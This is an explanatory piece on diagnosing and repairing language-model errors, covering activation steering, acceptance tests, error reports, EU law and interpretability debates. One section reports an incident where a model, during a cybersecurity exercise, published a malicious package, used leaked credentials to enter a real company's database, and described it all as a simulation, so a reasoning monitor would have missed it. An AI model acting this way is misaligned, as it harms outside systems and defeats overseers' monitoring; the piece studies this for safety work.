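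Applying the same push to a model's activations on every input affects right answers as well as wrong ones. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) propose MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which adjusts the push to each input and sometimes abstains. "Abstention" here means leaving the activations unchanged, not declining to answer.

MERA starts with a probe w that predicts the model's error from an activation h, where the error is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. If the predicted error w · h is above a threshold α, MERA makes the smallest change that brings it down to α:

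h_new = h + ((α − w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

If the predicted error is 0.6 and α is 0.4, the change brings it to 0.4. If it is already 0.3, nothing happens. (The paper also gives a shorter formula for the strength of the push, but it has a sign error. It would steer only when the predicted error is already below α, and would raise it to α.)

The threshold comes from a separate set of N labelled examples. MERA tries K values of α and accepts one only if the gain in accuracy exceeds

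b = √(log(2K/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the accepted risk that the gain isn't real. If no value passes, MERA doesn't steer on that task at all. With the paper's settings of K = 10 and δ = 0.01, 200 of the shop's lists would give b = 0.14, so steering would have to raise accuracy by 14 percentage points before MERA accepted it. To accept a gain of 5 points, the engineer would need about 1,500 lists.

Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks and read the answers in two ways, giving 60 combinations. Accuracy rose in 24, didn't change in 34, and fell very slightly in 2. The gains were largest in simple tasks such as spam detection. On exam questions with four options, only 3 of 24 combinations improved. Calibration was still worthwhile, because one method without it reduced accuracy to zero in six combinations.

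MERA would probably do little for Karen if the engineer used it unchanged. It steers the model away from error in general, which may be enough when there are two possible answers, but doesn't single out "lamp" among 20 products. A more promising design would steer the model towards the product that a probe reads, and use MERA's calibration to decide whether to steer. But the calibration controls only average accuracy on similar inputs, and Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task might harm unrelated abilities.

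### Choosing a feature that has an effect

Engineers can also steer a model with features from a dictionary such as a sparse autoencoder, but two features that look alike may have different effects. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Two features for "green" were active at the same token, with similar example texts and top output words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

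The features differed in which later features they connect to. The one with no effect connects to features for colour codes in software. When the model was asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

They then tested whether these connections could help predict which feature would work. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer. A score of 0 means that Claude always put the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. Claude scored 0.457 with example texts alone, 0.381 when it also saw the later features, and 0.355 when it saw the top output words as well. Its predictions from example texts alone were hardly better than guessing, and they were still poor with all the information. For now, an engineer with several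 candidate features for Karen's product should test each one.

### An acceptance test

Before using a repair, the engineer needs to know how many errors it fixes, how many right answers it breaks, and whether something simpler works better. In an invented example, the unmodified model correctly answers a question about the eleventh customer for 710 of 1,000 new lists.

| Repair | Errors fixed, of 290 | Right answers broken, of 710 | Accuracy |
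|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71% |
| Steering towards the probe's product | 130 | 28 | 81% |
| Random direction, equal length, same trigger | 21 | 19 | 71% |
| Prompt that asks for Karen's full line first | 232 | 6 | 94% |
| Fine-tuning on other lists | 270 | 4 | 98% |

The steering works, because the random direction fixes about as many answers as it breaks. But the prompt and the fine-tuned model are better options for the shop, and without those two rows for comparison, the steering's gain of 10 points would have looked like a success.

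The gain also depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with:

change in accuracy = e · r − (1 − e) · b

Here e is the error rate before steering, r is the share of errors fixed, and b is now the share of right answers broken. The steering fixes 45% of errors and breaks 3.9% of right answers, so it raises accuracy only where the error rate is above about 8%. The error rate for the first customer on the list is 1%, so steering there would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points. The engineer should test every position on the list, or steer only the middle positions.

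Several other checks belong in the test:

- **Fix the scoring rule in advance.** In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), one set of steered responses counted as 92.3% abstentions under one rule and 79.0% under another.
- **Include a positive control,** such as Liu's refusal test.
- **Use several random directions or sets of heads,** with the same strength and the same trigger as the repair.
- **Check nearby questions.** These include other customers, reversed questions and changed orders. *Scalpel and Brush* notes that an edit counts as successful only if the target changes and the rest stays intact.
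- **Check unrelated abilities.** The engineer can rerun the shop's regression suite and a general benchmark. A small test can miss rare damage. Even the colour repair, which broke none of 496 right answers, could have a true breakage rate of up to about 0.6%.
- **Read whole answers.** *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to its original task partway through an answer, while the steering was still active. A test that scores only the first token would miss this.

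Prompts don't always do better in such comparisons. Liu tried ten prompts, and none reliably helped. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

### When no repair passes

If nothing passes, the shop can still use the probe to decide which answers to hold back. Liu's probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.61, but the best of five simpler uncertainty measures reached only 0.57. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Sampling ten answers per question and taking the most common one gave 72.7% without holding anything back, but took ten times the compute.

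Another option is to steer the model towards saying that it doesn't know. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this on factual questions. Among errors where the model was uncertain, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in a Llama model, 30 in a Qwen model and 18 in a Gemma model. Among confident errors, they rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. The method therefore misses most confident errors, which give the user no warning.

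For the shop, a mismatch between the probe and the model's answer is probably more useful as a trigger for a database lookup. A false alarm then adds one query and doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

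## Explaining the error to others

Suppose the shop sent Karen a clock before anyone noticed the error. The developer who maintains the assistant will want to know why, and Karen and an auditor may too. Each needs a different explanation, but the engineer should first write one full report and base all the explanations on it, so that they don't contradict each other.

### What goes into the report

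This table reuses the invented results for the shop's lists and adds one more, the copying test with its control.

| Part of the report | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and rate | Asked about the 11th of 20 customers, the model names the next customer's product in 34 of 200 lists (17%) and some other wrong product in 24 (12%). |
| Conditions covered | One model version, randomness off, one product per customer, the shop's usual layout. No tests with changed or cancelled orders. |
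| Proposed cause | In many of the 34 errors, the position signal points one line too far down. |
| Supporting interventions | Restoring the activation at the customer's name in the question repairs 21 of the 34. Copying the last-token activation from those 21 runs into different lists gives the product on line 12 in 17 cases. Copying from 21 correct runs does so once. |
| Rivals not excluded | The search for a customer may match the line below, where the model still holds information about the previous customer. The other 13 errors may have different causes. |
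| What would refute it | A different line moves below the customer's, and the model usually still gives the old wrong product. |

The copying test can't rule out the rival explanation in the table, because a search that matches the wrong line could also land one line too low in the new list. The engineer should say so in the report, since a reader would otherwise take the result of 17 out of 21 as proof that the signal slipped.

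The rate matters because a single run can be misleading. In September 2026, Anthropic described a research model that had broken into other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity exercise and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

The last row of the table should describe a result that others can reproduce, preferably from the model's answers alone. Here, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test that puts Diana's ring below Karen's lamp.

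### Three explanations of the same error

A supported explanation might read:

> In 17% of our test lists, the assistant gave the product of the customer listed one line below the correct customer. In 21 of these 34 errors, correcting the model's internal state at the customer's name restored the right answer. The model probably looks one line too far down, but we haven't ruled out that it searches for the customer's name and wrongly matches it to the line below. We tested one version of the model, on lists of 20 customers with one product each.

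An overstated one:

> The model knew that Karen had ordered the lamp, but two attention heads confused her with Louis, who ordered the clock. We have corrected these heads, so this can't happen again.

And an uninformative one:

> The model's attention mechanism did not correctly capture the relationship between the customer and the product. Like all AI systems, our assistant can make mistakes.

The overstated explanation is the easiest to understand and probably the most convincing. But the probe found the right product in only 16 of the 34 errors, which is weak support for saying the model "knew". The two heads had effects of 0.34 and 0.21 on one prompt, so they weren't the whole cause even there. Testing 200 or 1,000 lists couldn't justify "can't happen again". The explanation also tells Karen what Louis bought.

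The uninformative explanation is true, but it would be equally true if the model had named the product on line 3, so it doesn't help anyone guess which customers are at risk or what to change. The supported explanation does help, because it implies that the shop should worry about the middle of long lists and that the wrong product will usually come from a neighbouring entry.

### Developers, customers and auditors

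A developer needs the whole report, plus the code, the prompts and the exact layers and tokens, but this detail isn't enough on its own. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that doesn't help someone debug a failure. They recommend stating who can act on a finding, what that person can do and where it is likely to apply. For the shop's developer, the report should include a recommendation such as "ask for the customer's full line first", with the 94% accuracy it achieved.

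Karen needs to know that the assistant read out another customer's product, that the lamp is on its way and that the shop now checks orders against its database. If she asks about the cause, the engineer has to base the answer on her case. A slipped signal seems to explain about six in ten of the next-line errors, so giving every affected customer that explanation would mislead many of them. The engineer traced Karen's prompt and found that restoring the activation at her name closed 75% of the gap to the working run, so "the assistant probably looked at the wrong line" is a fair answer.

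An auditor must be able to check the explanation without trusting the people who wrote it. To do this, the auditor needs the saved prompts and outputs, the model files, the rule for excluding cases, and a record of the searches that found nothing. The team should also keep the faulty version of the model after fine-tuning it, because nobody can rerun the patching experiments without the original.

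### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some people a right to an explanation, but Karen probably isn't one of them. Article 86 covers decisions based on listed "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to education, and the list doesn't include order assistants. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

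The same kind of error in a recruitment tool could easily fall under Article 86. Suppose a model attributes one applicant's degree to the next person on the list, and an employer rejects the first applicant because of it. The rejected applicant can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The employer would probably meet this requirement by saying, "The system summarised your application and wrongly left out your degree, which we require." The article does not require the employer to explain the model's attention heads.

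The Act places further duties on companies that supply high-risk systems, but none of these requires a mechanistic account of an individual error. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe, where applicable, any features of the system that help explain its output. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The technical documentation must cover the system's general logic and main design choices. This is the closest the Act comes to internal mechanisms, but a supplier can describe a system's design without knowing what circuits it learned in training.

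Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a supplier must investigate after a serious incident, such as one that seriously harms someone's health. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so an engineer who rushes to edit the model's weights could break this rule. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a company has to check which duties already apply to it.

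EU data protection law gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation uses a counterfactual input, which can be produced without access to the model's activations.

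### How Anthropic investigates its own models

The most detailed public explanations of this kind go well beyond what the law requires. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now puts more effort into work that could help safety within 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team made this change partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and partly because a series of incidents needed forensic investigation and a public explanation.

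The September assessment covers four of these incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's systems. The prompt stated there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's live database.

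The model's written reasoning repeatedly referred to all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and admitted it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's statements alone.

The company's better evidence came from changing what the model saw. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of output from the incident separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The company then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%,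 but it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. A line stating outright that the server was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

These results are strong evidence against the July explanation. If a belief in the simulation had caused the attacks, weakening that belief should have reduced them. Another test suggests momentum as the cause. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the text, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

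The evidence from the activations is much weaker. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, produced a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly described the environment as simulated.

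That 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears in a genuine simulation. "Real" may also just mean "working", for example in the autoencoder text that described a real payment page loading. Anthropic notes that the autoencoders' texts can contain made-up claims. It considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and says the evidence only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

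The company also looked for the cause of the behaviour in training and found no single one. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain why newer models show less of it. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Relying on a model's own account of an error is risky. A monitor that read the written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning made it seem that nothing real was at stake.

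Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to more transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. A later case came to light when the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states at the start that these actions occurred in nine of 43 runs, and it was published alongside an independent report.

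### How much can anyone explain?

Researchers disagree about how complete such explanations can become and whether completeness is worth pursuing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and developing new ones only when those fail.

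Proxy tasks are attractive because they can reveal researchers' mistakes, while an elegant explanation may survive for years untested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

Critics reply that this favors the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that prompting and other outside methods don't, so when both compete on the same metric, the work that survives is whatever improved the metric, even if it didn't help anyone understand the model. In a comment on the DeepMind post, another critic doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful.

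The shop's case gives some support to both sides. A pragmatic engineer would have tried the new prompt, reached 94% and stopped, which is the right decision for the shop. But that engineer would have had no reason to suspect that cancelling Karen's lamp might also cancel Peter's. Researchers found the corresponding fault in box-tracking models by first working out a mechanism. The DeepMind team does allow such exploration if it has a time limit and ends in a proxy task.

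A much more demanding view is that debugging should end in a guarantee. The engineer would define a limited set of inputs, such as all lists of 20 customers in the shop's layout, and prove that the repaired model never gives a neighbour's product for any of them. Testing can't establish this, because 100 names and 100 products allow about 10⁷⁸ such lists, and a clean result on 1,000 random ones is still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. The aim isn't absurd, since software engineers already prove limited properties of programs far too large to verify as a whole.

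Such a guarantee is a long way off for language models, though. Automatic provers struggle with standard attention, the part that connects words, and real customers don't keep to a formally defined set of inputs. When asked about robust guarantees in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda replied, "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." The interview's summary proposes a lower standard of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. If the shop needs a guarantee now, it can have ordinary software copy the product from the database into the answer.

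Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the whole approach is mistaken. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect neural networks to be just as hard to explain from their parts. Their strongest argument is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases where the risks often are. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use those to monitor and control models directly.

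An explanation of Karen's error, however, only has to cover one kind of mistake on one kind of list, so it can be short without compressing the model. The point about unusual cases still applies, since neither of the engineer's patches repaired 7 of the 34 errors. Hendrycks and Hiscott's further claim that interpretability has had almost no returns looks too strong now that researchers have used a mechanism to find new failures in box tracking. The two approaches also overlap more than their argument suggests. A reader who replied to them had studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius, and found that 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed individually. Three of the five groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

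The most optimistic recent argument comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That conclusion is why they train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% have one main function (counting each neuron's two directions separately), about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with trillions of parameters.

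If that holds up, engineers could study a model's own neurons instead of an imperfect copy, which would remove one source of error from their explanations. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. testingthewaters (2026) replies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the percentages also depend on which texts are used. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, malicious prompts, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters suggests testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

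Karen's list is a pattern of that last kind, since nothing in training links her to a lamp. The neurons in Cammarata's audit also belong to the MLPs, which work on one token at a time, so even a perfect catalogue of what they do would not explain why an attention head attended to line 12.
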